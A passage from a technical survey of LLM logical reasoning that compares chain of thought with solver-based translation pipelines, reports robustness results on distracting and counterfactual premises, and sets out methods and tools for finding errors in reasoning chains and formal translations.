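The comparison between the two datasets is also uneven because the best ZebraLogic result came from a prompt with a worked example, while the EntailmentBank prompt had none. Without an example, GPT-4o did no better on ZebraLogic with Prolog than with chain of thought. The example helped because it showed the model how to state each clue as a constraint. Without one, the model often wrote code that tried to work out the solution itself, leaving less for the solver to do. Each program could also have up to ten attempts if it failed to run, but the extra attempts made no difference to GPT-4o's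 results on medium-sized puzzles when the prompt included an example.

He and Wang's arithmetic results come closer to a controlled experiment. GSM-Hard takes school maths problems from the benchmark GSM8K and replaces a number with a much larger one. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 69.1%. With Python and no worked example, it fell from 87.7% to 75.7%, so Python was more accurate than chain of thought only on the problems with larger numbers. The story and the required operations are the same in both versions, which suggests that the model struggled with the calculation.

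The ZebraLogic scores come from an old model. The four models that Wang and colleagues tested solved nearly every LogicalDeduction puzzle with chain of thought, so small searches no longer cause many errors. But those puzzles have at most seven objects, or 5,040 possible orders, so the results do not show how the same models would do on the largest ZebraLogic grids.

### Irrelevant text

Adding premises never removes a proof, so irrelevant text should not reduce a solver's accuracy unless it contains a contradiction. Without a contradiction, any loss of accuracy must come from translating the text into logic or from a search that runs out of time.

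*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) tested this with 520 yes-or-no questions from LogicBench. It added up to four extra sentences before each problem. Some were sentences from Wikipedia articles, such as one about the distance between two places. Some were general statements from FOLIO, such as "All dresses are clothes". The rest were tautologies, such as "True is not false". The study tested GPT-4o mini and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

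On average, accuracy with chain of thought stayed at 73% to 74% whichever kind of sentence the researchers added, while accuracy with translation fell by 4 to 11 points. The results for GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the seven models, show the effect of each kind of sentence.

| Added sentences | Chain of thought | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 84% |
| From Wikipedia | 80% | 82% |
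| Tautologies | 82% | 79% |
| From FOLIO | 81% | 73% |

The Wikipedia sentences did the least harm, although they are the hardest to express in first-order logic. Hoppe and colleagues explain that the models mostly left them out, which is correct for irrelevant sentences. The other two kinds look like part of a logic problem, so the models tried to translate them. The tautologies need symbols for "true" and "false" that the prescribed notation lacked, so the solver rejected the formulas.

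Much of the drop in accuracy comes from how the researchers scored translations that failed to run. With FOLIO sentences added, 74% of GPT-4o mini's translations ran, and 80% of those gave the right answer. For the rest, the system guessed at random, with a 50% chance of being right. The expected accuracy is 0.74 × 80% + 0.26 × 50%, or about 72%, close to the reported 73%. The translations that ran were about as accurate as chain of thought, so using chain of thought instead of guessing when a translation failed would have made the drop much smaller. For the weakest model, Gemma 2 9B, only 4% of the translations ran, so its score of 52% comes almost entirely from guessing.

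Notation can matter as much as the added text. Llama 3.1 70B gained 12 points on the original problems when it wrote its formulas in TPTP, a notation made for theorem provers, instead of textbook symbols.

Wang and colleagues found that distracting sentences hurt chain of thought more than they hurt the solver pipeline. They added two kinds of distraction to their problems with six to nine steps. The first repeats facts and rules with other people's names, and it had no clear effect on either method, however much they added. The second adds facts and rules that lead to valid conclusions, but not to the one in question. As the researchers raised the chance of adding these from 20% to 100%, chain of thought fell from 83.0% to 77.0% and the solver pipeline from 86.7% to 83.7%.

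Chain of thought lost 18 of the 300 problems and the solver lost 9, which is weak evidence for a difference. The evidence is even weaker because chain of thought scored only 78.7% on the version without distractions, less than with a few distracting rules added. Extra rules are unlikely to help, so scores on this set probably vary by several points for other reasons. The kind of error is more informative. Of the 18 problems that chain of thought lost, 16 had True or False as the correct answer, so the distracting rules mostly led the model to miss proofs and seldom led it to accept false ones.

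The two studies differ in ways that could easily produce opposite results. The distracting rules from Wang and colleagues have the same form as the other sentences, so they are easy to translate, but a model that reasons in ordinary language may follow them for several steps before finding that they don't help. The sentences from Hoppe and colleagues are off-topic and easy to ignore, and the prompt included a warning that some of the text might be irrelevant. But they introduce new vocabulary and sentence forms, which weaker models turned into invalid formulas. Stronger models make fewer syntax errors, so this effect should shrink as models improve. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of distraction on the same model, which would show how much each difference contributes.

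### Premises that contradict common knowledge

The validity of a deduction does not depend on whether its premises are true. If a text says that all men are immortal and Socrates is a man, it follows that Socrates is immortal. A model that relies on what it learned in training may still answer that he is mortal.

Hoppe and colleagues inserted a negation into the premises of LogicBench problems so that the correct answer changed. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points on average, with and without a solver. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 80% to 68% with chain of thought, and from 84% to 64% with textbook formulas and a solver.

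The solver works only with the formulas it is given, but the model that writes them may be influenced by facts it learned in training, such as that men are mortal. This could explain why the solver's results fell. The translations ran about as often as before, so the additional errors must be in their meaning. The model probably left out the inserted "not" or put it in the wrong place.

The new premises in this experiment contradict common knowledge, but they also contain an extra negation, which might be harder to handle even in a sentence about invented creatures. The balance of correct answers also changed, from 65% "no" in the original test set to an even split in the altered set of 160 problems. A method that tends to answer "no" would therefore lose accuracy even if the new premises were no harder.

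Bansal and colleagues used a set of problems without the extra negation. Wu and colleagues had made it from 81 FOLIO problems by replacing the main nouns with implausible ones, which leaves the logical form and the correct label unchanged. In the ferry problem, this would mean replacing "ferry" with "teapot" throughout. Bansal and colleagues tested LINC and chain of thought on both the original and altered problems, using a vote over ten outputs for each.

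| Model | Chain of thought, original | Chain of thought, nouns replaced | LINC, original | LINC, nouns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

LINC's accuracy changed by less than five points, or at most four problems, with every model. Chain of thought lost 26 points with Mistral and 20 with Llama, but was about as steady as LINC with the other three models. Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen2.5 7B is no larger than Mistral or Llama. All five models lost more than 10 points when they had to give a label without any reasoning, so writing out the steps seems to reduce the loss somewhat.

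LINC's accuracy was steadier, but chain of thought scored higher with every model, even with the implausible nouns. LINC may have been steadier partly because its scores started low. If its translation of the original problem already loses the proof, replacing a noun can't cause an additional failure on that problem.

Hoppe and colleagues found a large drop with a solver, while Bansal and colleagues did not, because the two studies made different kinds of changes. Replacing a noun only changes the name of a predicate, and the solver's result does not depend on names. Inserting a "not" changes the formula itself, so the model's translation has to include it in the right place. A solver therefore prevents errors caused by unfamiliar content as long as the model translates the sentences in the usual way, but it does not correct a mistranslation.

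### Reasoning before each formula

Bansal and colleagues also tried to raise LINC's accuracy without making it less steady. In their method, NSCoT, the model writes a short explanation of each sentence before translating it, and Prover9 still does the deduction. An example in the prompt explains that "No good things are bad" means that if something is good, it cannot be bad. This explanation translates almost word for word into the formula ∀x (Good(x) → ¬Bad(x)).

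| Model | LINC | NSCoT | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.9% | 53.9% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 68.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.4% | 63.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.1% | 71.1% | 75.5% |

On FOLIO's 204 validation problems, NSCoT scored 1 to 10 points higher than LINC with every model, and came within 5 points of chain of thought with all but Gemma. This suggests that part of LINC's deficit came from hasty translation rather than from the limits of first-order logic. NSCoT's advantage over LINC grew slightly as the number of premises rose from two to eight.

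NSCoT was about as steady as LINC when the nouns changed. On the original versions of those 81 problems, however, it beat LINC only with Qwen2.5 32B and did worse with three of the other models. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is because of how Wu and colleagues selected the problems. The selected problems average 4.3 premises, compared with 5.3 in the full validation set, so there may have been less for the explanations to improve.

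## Finding errors in written reasoning

A wrong label shows that a chain of thought failed, but not where. To find the error, a reader has to compare the chain with the premises line by line and look for the first faulty line that the answer depends on, since later lines can follow correctly from that one and still be wrong.

### Five checks

1. List the premises the chain uses, including any that the model mentions only in passing.
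2. Check that each of them is in the text.
3. Check that every other line follows from those premises and from earlier lines.
4. Check that the proof reaches the conclusion in question, or its negation.
5. Check that the stated answer matches what the proof reached.

To find an error in a long chain, it helps to start at the answer and trace back through the steps it depends on. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool that draws these dependencies. One test user, a mathematics student, traced the wrong answer of a 97-step calculation back to one subtraction. The subtraction required borrowing from the thousands digit, but the model never reduced that digit. She also found errors that the model had noticed and tried to correct. A reader can skip any error that the answer does not depend on.

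A model can make an error by treating a claim as a premise only because it wrote that claim earlier. In another of the tool's test cases, DeepSeek-R1 introduced some baseball statistics with phrases such as "I recall" and "but I'm not sure". It later treated them as established, although it had found no new evidence.

In the third check, steps that use a conditional or depend on separate cases need extra care. Given "if A then B", one can infer not-A from not-B, but inferring A from B is the fallacy of the converse. If the premises leave two cases open, the argument has to cover both.

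The fourth check works differently when the answer is Uncertain, because there is no proof to follow to its end. The model is then claiming that no proof exists in either direction. A reader can confirm this with two countermodels, one to the conclusion and one to its negation, as in the ferry problem. Zheng and colleagues print a chain that would fail this test. Its premises include these:

- If a Netflix show is popular, Karen binge-watches it.
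- Karen downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it.
- "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show, and Karen does not download it.

The model correctly worked out that Karen does not binge-watch "Black Mirror", but then wrote that nothing follows about whether the show is popular. She would binge-watch it if it were popular, so it is not popular, and the correct answer to "'Black Mirror' is popular" is False.

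### Two chains checked

Wang and colleagues show a chain of thought that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a ProofWriter problem about four people. The most relevant premises are that Bob is big, cold, furry and smart, and that smart people are green. Claude had to judge the statement "Bob is white." It answered False, but the answer key lists Unknown.

| Line in the chain, shortened | Where it comes from | Verdict |
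|---|---|---|
| Bob is smart. | Stated in the text | Correct |
| Bob is green. | Smart people are green. | Correct |
| Bob is furry and big. | Stated, and also follows from rules | Correct, but not needed |
| A person has only one colour. | Nowhere in the text | First bad step |
| Bob is not white. | He is green and has only one colour. | Valid, but depends on the bad step |
| Answer: False | Matches the line above | Consistent |

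The reasoning fails only the second check. Someone who looked only for invalid inferences would find no error, because "Bob is not white" does follow from "Bob is green" and "a person has only one colour". But the prompt had told the model to use only explicit premises, and Claude's phrase "typically in logic problems" shows that the one-colour rule was an assumption.

Without the incorrect line, the chain ends at "Bob is green", which doesn't settle whether he is white. The answer key is right to say Unknown, because if Bob is green and has all the properties in the text, every premise can hold whether or not he is white. As Wang and colleagues point out, the answer would be False under a closed-world assumption, because nothing proves that Bob is white. Claude did not make that argument, so even under that assumption it would have reached the correct label through bad reasoning.

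The second chain, by GPT-5, evaluates the statement that Teresa is mournful, creates a memorial garden and helps the community heal. The labelled answer is Uncertain, but GPT-5 answered True. It wrote that the text explicitly states the first two parts, and for the garden it quoted a sentence that is not in the text. The only premise that mentions memorial gardens is about someone called Amir.

Both claims fail the second check, but the first may still be true. Teresa does not feel calm, so she has not found peace. She faces trouble, so she is sad. If she were sad and made art, she would find peace, so she does not make art. One premise is that she expresses sorrow or makes art, so she expresses sorrow. If "mournful" means the same as expressing sorrow, the first claim is true, although GPT-5 did not prove it. The claim about the garden cannot be proved from the text, so that line makes the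 answer wrong.

### What researchers found in larger samples

Saparov and He designed PrOntoQA so that a program could check each step of a model's reasoning. A simple grammar generates all of PrOntoQA's sentences, so a parser can turn each line of the model's chain of thought back into a formula and compare it with the rules. In 2022, they tested models in the GPT-3 family this way and found that most individual steps were valid. The models had more trouble choosing which step to take when several were valid.

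Suppose the question is whether Rex the cat is a mammal, and the text says that cats are pets and carnivores, and that carnivores are mammals. "Rex is a pet" is a valid step, but it doesn't help prove that Rex is a mammal. A model that takes this step and never goes back to derive "Rex is a carnivore" passes the first three checks and fails the fourth.

Later studies used language models as judges, since no simple parser can read free-form English. Wang and colleagues collected 169 wrong chains that GPT-5 wrote for their generated problems. Four models sorted the chains into three categories, and the votes of the two stronger judges counted double. At least three judges agreed on 148 of the chains.

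| Proof steps | Reasoning error | Invented fact | Empty or broken output | Chains judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 7 | 8 (53.3%) | 0 | 15 |
| 3–5 | 26 | 8 (23.5%) | 0 | 34 |
| 6–9 | 32 | 7 (17.5%) | 1 | 40 |
| 10–13 | 31 | 5 (12.5%) | 4 | 40 |
| 14–17 | 33 | 2 (5.0%) | 5 | 40 |
| All | 129 (76.3%) | 30 (17.8%) | 10 (5.9%) | 169 |

The share of GPT-5's errors that are invented facts falls steeply as proofs get longer, but the model did not necessarily invent fewer facts. The researchers judged at most 40 errors per level, and GPT-5 made many more than that on the longer proofs. If the accuracy figures in the previous section are GPT-5's, which seems likely, it made about 122 errors on the 300 longest problems. Five percent of that is about 6 invented facts, compared with 8 on the 300 shortest. The estimates for the levels in between range from about 7 to 13, so the number of invented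 facts shows no clear trend, while the number of other errors increases.

The "reasoning error" category includes misread premises, invalid inferences, self-contradictions and correct steps followed by the wrong answer. No category covers failing to find a proof, although most errors on long proofs came from problems with a definite answer, where a proof existed. Many of the 129 chains may therefore have stopped too early. The judges also saw the correct answer, which probably made real errors easier to find but may have led them to mark a harmless line as an error.

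Zheng and colleagues used more specific categories for their wrong FOLIO chains: missed cases, the converse fallacy, added common sense and misquoted premises. They read some chains to find the main patterns, then used an automatic pipeline to label the errors. The first two categories account for about 66% of the errors.

In one example of a missed case, the question is whether James has lunch in the company building. The premises imply that he does if he is a manager and that he doesn't if he isn't, but they don't establish whether he is one. The model considered only the first case and answered True instead of Uncertain. In an example of the converse fallacy, one premise is that people in the club who often perform in talent shows are very engaged with school events. From the possibility that Bonnie is very engaged, the model inferred that she often performs in talent shows.

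This pipeline had no category for failures to find a proof either, so it could not record the "Black Mirror" error as one. The two studies' percentages are also not comparable, because the studies used different problems, models and categories.

### Correct steps and a wrong answer

In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) found errors that only the fifth check can catch. Their problems are calculations with True and False rather than deductions from premises. Each problem defines an operator with a table and asks for the result of applying it several times. For example, the operator BLIF gives True only if its first input is True and its second is False. If A is True, B is False and C is True, then A BLIF B is True, so (A BLIF B) BLIF C is True BLIF True, which is False. The invented names keep a model from relying on what it has learned about words like "and".

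Claude Sonnet 4 answered 31 of 450 seven-operation problems incorrectly. In all 31, every step was correct and the last one gave True, but the model answered False. The researchers showed each of these chains of reasoning to Claude in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly every time, and GPT-4o did so for 30 of the 31. In tests that mixed several operators in one problem, 17 of Claude's 19 errors were of this kind.

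The cause of the errors is unclear. Length alone cannot explain them, because Claude made only 5 errors on the 450 problems with eight operations. Random slips are also an unlikely cause, since they would sometimes have turned False into True. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote out its steps anyway.

A more detailed prompt made the model look up each step in the table and then fill in a final answer. On a new set of 300 problems, this prompt reduced the errors from 34 to none. But it changed both the steps and how the model gave its answer, so the result does not show which change helped.

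When Rao and colleagues reran the 31 problems with the model's randomness setting at zero, only 46% failed in the same way, so their claim that the fault is structural rather than random may be too strong.

It is not known how common this error is in deduction. GPT-4 did something similar in the platypus problem, where it wrote that the premises contained no evidence and then answered False. Wang and colleagues counted such cases as reasoning errors, so there is no separate figure for them among the 169 judged errors. The fifth check is easy to automate, because a second call to the model can compare the end of the proof with the stated answer.

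### Whether the chain produced the answer

The five checks test an argument, but they cannot show whether the model used that argument to reach its answer. A model might reach an answer because of a familiar pattern in the question and then write a plausible proof for it. Rao and colleagues cite a finding by Turpin and colleagues that a written explanation can differ from the process that produced the answer.

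Rao and colleagues consider their 31 cases the opposite problem, in which the reasoning is faithful and only the output fails. This is debatable, because if a model ends its proof with True and then answers False, something other than the proof must have influenced the answer.

Their study also shows that the written steps matter more for some problems than for others. When a problem had five ANDs or five ORs in a row, GPT-4o gave the right answer every time in a single token (a unit of text about the size of a short word), without writing down how it reached the answer.

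The results were different for an unfamiliar operator called TARN, which gives True only if both inputs are False. On problems with two operations, GPT-4o usually answered in a few words and was right only 36% of the time. In a separate test with 30 such problems, asking it to show its work raised its accuracy from 33% to 100%. But response length is an indirect measure, and the researchers did not look inside the models.

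The visible chain may also be incomplete. Chen and colleagues note that chat products often summarise or hide a model's intermediate steps. GPT-5 does much of its reasoning in hidden text, so the chains judged in Wang and colleagues' study were probably accounts written after that reasoning.

Whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer matters less when the proof is valid, because a valid proof from the premises establishes the label however the model found it. A bad step is a flaw in the argument, but it may not have caused the wrong answer. We can test this by changing the problem. If Claude still labels "Bob is white" False after the text adds that people can have several colours, its assumption that they have only one probably did not cause the error.

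### Checking steps with a solver

A solver can perform the third check if a model first translates the chain into formulas. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the translation and Z3 for the logic. Their program goes through the chain one line at a time:

1. The model translates the line, reusing earlier predicates where it can. If repeated attempts fail, the program marks the line untranslatable.
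2. If the formulas accepted so far contradict the line, the program marks it as a contradiction.
3. If they imply the line, the program accepts it.
4. Otherwise, the model looks for further premises in the text or in common sense. If these are consistent with the earlier formulas and imply the line, the program accepts it. If not, it marks the line ungrounded.

A second model can then judge whether the added premises are acceptable.

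In the paper's example, a child called Charlie was born in 2005, and one line of the chain is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This does not follow from his birth year by logic alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Z3 can then prove the line.

If the line had been "Charlie is at most 15", Z3 could neither prove nor refute it from the same premise, so the line would be ungrounded. Feng and colleagues call this a contradiction, but an upper limit of 18 does not rule out an age of 15.

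The method was tested on ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and tax-law questions from SARA. The last column below follows from the other three.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, passed | Correct answers, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

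On ProofWriter, the verdict predicts well whether the answer is right. On the other two datasets, a failed check is almost useless for judging the answer, since most chains fail and about four in five of those still have the right answer. The figures compare the verdict only with the final answer, so they do not measure how often a flagged line was wrong.

The ProofWriter sample contained no problems whose correct answer was Unknown, so it did not test for errors like the one about Bob. The fourth step might even let that error through, if the model added "a person has only one colour" as common sense and the second model did not reject it. But the program needs added premises, since only 3.3% of the ProofWriter chains passed without them.

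*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin) has the model translate the whole argument at once into a Python program for Z3. The program lists the stated claims, definitions, any common knowledge the argument needs, and the conclusion. Before testing the conclusion, it checks that the claims don't contradict one another and that the model has not included the conclusion among the definitions or common knowledge. The result covers the argument as a whole, so it does not locate the first bad step.

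Pei and colleagues tried this on 240 real chains of thought that people had labelled for logical correctness. Half answered questions from StrategyQA and half from MuSiQue.

| Model and questions | Model judges the chain alone | FoVer, all chains | FoVer, translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, StrategyQA | 79.2% | 59.2% | 82.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, StrategyQA | 75.8% | 68.3% | 82.8% |
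| GPT-4o, MuSiQue | 55.0% | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MuSiQue | 64.2% | 78.3% | 84.7% |

FoVer helped on MuSiQue, where the models on their own often rejected sound reasoning. It did worse on StrategyQA, whose wording is vaguer. Between 7% and 28% of the translations did not run, and the researchers counted them all as wrong.

FoVer was also used to solve ProofWriter problems directly. When the translation ran, FoVer's answer differed from the answer key only where FoVer answered True or False and the key was Unknown. In the cases of this kind that were examined by hand, the premises did determine whether the statement was true or false. So if a chain passes all five checks and still disagrees with the key, the key may be wrong.

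The tool by Chen and colleagues combines solver checks with a web search for factual claims. A language model splits the chain into sentences, picks out the checkable claims and identifies the earlier sentences each one depends on. It then translates each claim with those sentences for Z3, which tests whether the claim follows from them.

People had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences in 13 chains. The tool found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were errors. GPT-5, given a simple prompt to judge each sentence, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were errors. These figures combine factual and logical errors, so they do not measure the solver's performance alone.

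### False alarms and false passes

Many of the false alarms come from steps that a careful reader would accept. Chen and colleagues report that their tool flags any step that contains a small leap or unstated assumption. They tolerate these false alarms because they consider a missed error worse than an unnecessary warning, and they leave the final decision to the user.

A solver-based check can also fail a chain because of a statement that plays no part in the proof. Feng and colleagues print a ProofWriter chain that correctly proves that a mouse visits a rabbit. The mouse eats the tiger, so the tiger visits the mouse, so the mouse is big, so the mouse visits the rabbit. The chain also includes a statement that nothing else in the text eats anything. That statement is false, because the rabbit eats the dog, but the proof doesn't depend on it. The program marked the statement ungrounded and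 failed the chain.

The chain passed after the model rewrote it without the remark. Over the whole ProofWriter sample, rewriting failed chains raised the pass rate from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of correct answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. This suggests that rewriting mostly made the chains easier to verify and did little to improve the reasoning.

A checker can avoid this kind of false alarm by ignoring lines that the answer does not depend on. For example, the prompt that Zheng and colleagues used for their error labels lets the judge disregard trivial remarks that the argument never uses.

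The same mouse example contains a less obvious problem. One line of the chain is that the mouse is big, because the tiger visits it and anything that visits the mouse makes it big. The model translated this line as

(Visits(tiger, mouse) ∧ ∀x (Visits(x, mouse) → Big(mouse))) → Big(mouse)

This formula is true in every possible situation, whether or not the tiger visits the mouse, so Z3 accepts it without testing whether the mouse is big. The model translated the next two lines the same way, including the final one, that the mouse visits the rabbit.

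The error did no harm here because the tiger does visit the mouse, but these three lines would have passed even if it did not. Users of such a checker should therefore read the formulas for the lines that passed as well as the lines that failed.

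## Finding errors in formal translations

A formula can pass every automatic check and still differ in meaning from the sentence it translates, as the three formulas about the mouse did. Most failures of a symbolic pipeline are easier to find, so it helps to check each stage in order and rule out the simple explanations first.

### Five stages

| Question | Test | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
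| 1. Did the formulas parse? | Read the solver's error message | Syntax error, or a fault in the program that converts the formulas |
| 2. Did the solver finish? | Read the exit code | Time or memory limit, or an endless loop |
| 3. Are the premises consistent? | Try to prove a contradiction from the premises alone | Added or strengthened premise, or a text that contradicts itself |
| 4. Is each formula faithful? | No complete test exists | Meaning error |
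| 5. Does the reported label match the solver's result? | Compare the two | Faulty conversion of the result into a label |

A program can answer every question except the fourth, which requires comparing the formulas with the English text.

The model doesn't cause every failure at the first stage. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, the model writes formulas in a simple notation and a separate program rewrites them for Z3, Prolog or a constraint solver. For ProofWriter, that program translated "not" as Prolog's negation as failure, although the benchmark uses the open-world assumption. This could explain why four strong models each missed about eight of the 600 problems.

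At the second stage, Prolog can run forever even when the translation is correct. Given the rule "if X is next to Y, then Y is next to X", Prolog checks whether A is next to B by checking whether B is next to A, which leads back to the first check. Wang and colleagues avoided such loops with tabling, a Prolog feature that records the queries already made.

At the third stage, the error may be in the original text. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports seven FOLIO problems with contradictory premises. In four of them, one premise is that James works in the lab and the next is that he doesn't. A faithful translation of any of the seven has to be inconsistent.

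### Syntax or meaning?

The execution rate and the execution accuracy separate the first stage from the rest. If a system guesses whenever a translation fails to run, its expected score is

overall accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × g

where r is the execution rate, a is the execution accuracy and g is the chance that a guess is right, which is one third with three labels.

Two systems can get the same overall score for different reasons, which the score alone doesn't show. Suppose each system is tested on 100 problems. Only 60 of the first system's translations run, but 95% of those, or 57, give the right answer. Guessing on the other 40 problems adds about 13 correct answers, for a total of 70. All 100 of the second system's translations run, and 70 give the right answer. The first system needs better syntax, while the second needs formulas that match the meaning of the text.

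The formula also limits the possible execution rate when only the overall score is known. GPT-5 nano scored 45.0% on ProofWriter through the solver, so 17.5% of its translations ran if all of those gave the right answer, or 25% if only 80% of them did. On PrOntoQA, where a guess between two answers is right half the time, it scored 59.0%, which corresponds to an execution rate of 18% if every translation that ran gave the right answer. The scores would also fit translations that all ran but were often wrong. However, GPT-5 nano answered 98.8% of the ProofWriter problems correctly by chain of thought, so it could evidently interpret the sentences, and a problem with the required format is the more likely explanation for its low scores.

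Execution accuracy has two weaknesses as a measure of translation quality. Wang and colleagues point out that wrong formulas can still produce the right label. The translations that run may also come from easier problems, so fixing the syntax of the others might not make them as accurate.

### Errors by model size

Wang and colleagues ran open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters through the solver pipeline. The models with 1 to 4 billion parameters often wrote formulas that the solver rejected. Most of the larger ones wrote valid formulas, so their remaining errors were mainly in meaning. The researchers name duplicate predicates as the main cause of errors in the strongest models.

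Performance depended on more than model size. Qwen3 exceeded 90% execution accuracy on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA with only 4 billion parameters, while Gemma 3 needed 12 to 27 billion to be competitive. The DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters had execution rates near zero. They kept trying to solve the problems in ordinary language, although their instructions were to output only formulas. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' training rewarded reasoning more than following instructions.

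| Model | ProofWriter: solver | ProofWriter: chain of thought | PrOntoQA: solver | PrOntoQA: chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.0% | 90.2% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.8% | 80.5% | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 45.0% | 98.8% | 59.0% | 99.6% |

The researchers conclude that mid-sized open models nearly match GPT-5 as translators. The overall scores support this for Qwen3-32B, but Gemma 3 27B is about 10 points behind GPT-5 on both benchmarks.

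Small models make other kinds of errors besides syntax errors. Yu and colleagues sorted the errors of Qwen3-1.7B by type, and a single translation could contain several.

| Error | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas missing or impossible to parse | 12.5% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| Exclusive "or" lost or weakened | 30.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Rule written without ∀ | 14.3% | 28.6% | 11.9% |
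| Missing parentheses around part of a rule | 7.1% | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| One concept with two names | 2.8% | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| Other meaning errors | 2.8% | 1.0% | 10.7% |

With the solver, the model correctly answered 53% of separate test problems from ProverQA, 57% from ProofWriter and 67% from PrOntoQA. Without the solver, it answered between 78% and 83% correctly. At most one translation in eight could not be parsed, so most of the wrong answers probably came from formulas that the solver could run.

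Whether a mistake counts as an error of syntax or of meaning depends partly on the parser. Yu and colleagues' solver accepted rules without ∀, but a stricter parser would reject any formula with an unbound variable. That would lower the execution rate, but the solver would report these errors instead of silently accepting them.

### Kinds of meaning error

Kim and colleagues list errors found in earlier studies of students and language models, and add omitted premises, invented axioms and contradictions. An axiom is a formula that the solver or proof checker takes as given. Here are the main kinds, with examples from the harbour:

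| Error | Text | Faithful formula | Faulty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | Every ferry carries cars. | ∀x (Ferry(x) → CarriesCars(x)) | ∀x (Ferry(x) ∧ CarriesCars(x)) |
| Wrong quantifier | Some trawler sails at night. | ∃x (Trawler(x) ∧ SailsAtNight(x)) | ∀x (Trawler(x) → SailsAtNight(x)) |
| Wrong scope | If anything sails at night, the harbour is open. | ∀x (SailsAtNight(x) → Open(harbour)) | (∀x SailsAtNight(x)) → Open(harbour) |
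| Wrong direction | Every ferry carries cars. | ∀x (Ferry(x) → CarriesCars(x)) | ∀x (CarriesCars(x) → Ferry(x)) |
| Missing premise | The Marlin is a ferry. | Ferry(marlin) | none |
| Split predicate | The Marlin is a ferry. | Ferry(marlin) | FerryBoat(marlin), while the rules use Ferry |
| Invented axiom | nothing | none | SailsAtNight(heron) |

The faulty formula in the first row means that everything, including the harbour, is a ferry that carries cars. The second would let a solver prove that the Heron, a trawler, sails at night. The third means only that the harbour is open if everything sails at night, so the fact that the Gull sails at night is no longer enough to prove that the harbour is open. Scope errors, missing premises and split predicates in the premises usually only prevent a valid proof, while the other kinds of error can create false proofs.

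The solver's answer helps decide which formulas to read first. If the label is True or False, the proof lists the premises it used. If these and the conclusion are translated faithfully, the label follows from the text, and errors in the other formulas don't matter. If the label is Uncertain, an error in any formula could have prevented a proof, so none can be ruled out.

A countermodel can narrow the search for a translation error. Suppose the solver returns Uncertain for "The Marlin sails at night", and Mace4 finds a world in which the Marlin is a FerryBoat, is not a Ferry and sails at night. A reader would reject that world because a ferry boat is a ferry, so the error is that the translation doesn't link the two predicates.

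### Tests of faithfulness

The strictest test compares the model's formula with a reference formula. The solver tries to prove each formula from the other. If both proofs succeed, the formulas are logically equivalent, even if they look different. For example, a correct translation of "nothing that carries cars sails at night" can begin with either ∀x or ¬∃x.

A formula is too weak if only the proof from the reference to the formula succeeds, and too strong if only the reverse proof does. The test requires matching predicate names and a correct reference, but more than 40% of the FOLIO items in the audit had an incorrect reference. The test also rejects legitimate readings of an ambiguous sentence, and new problems usually have no reference.

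Comparing two independent translations of the same sentence can reveal errors without a reference translation. Kim and colleagues found that models translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with ∃ in one run and ∀ in another. If two translations of an unambiguous sentence mean different things, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because a model that regularly translates an exclusive "or" as inclusive will do so in both. Using a different model for the second translation may help, though different models can make the same errors. Comparing only the labels the solver returns is easier but misses more errors, since two translations can lose different premises and both give Uncertain.

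Consistency checks find only errors that lead to a contradiction. In the Lean experiments described below, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed 105 cases in which GPT-5 had added axioms to a finished translation, and classified only 12 as causing a contradiction.

Simple checks of names can find split predicates. Hoppe and colleagues had a program warn about three things:

- predicates or names that appear in the question but not in the premises
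- one predicate used with different numbers of arguments
- names that differ by only a few letters

GPT-4o mini's translations of the 520 original LogicBench problems triggered 161 warnings, and a single retry removed 54 of them. Across all models, the first type of warning was the most common. It can be a false alarm, because the text may not mention the flagged item at all. In FOLIO, for example, no premise mentions Joey, so a faithful translation of "Joey is a wild turkey" would trigger this warning.

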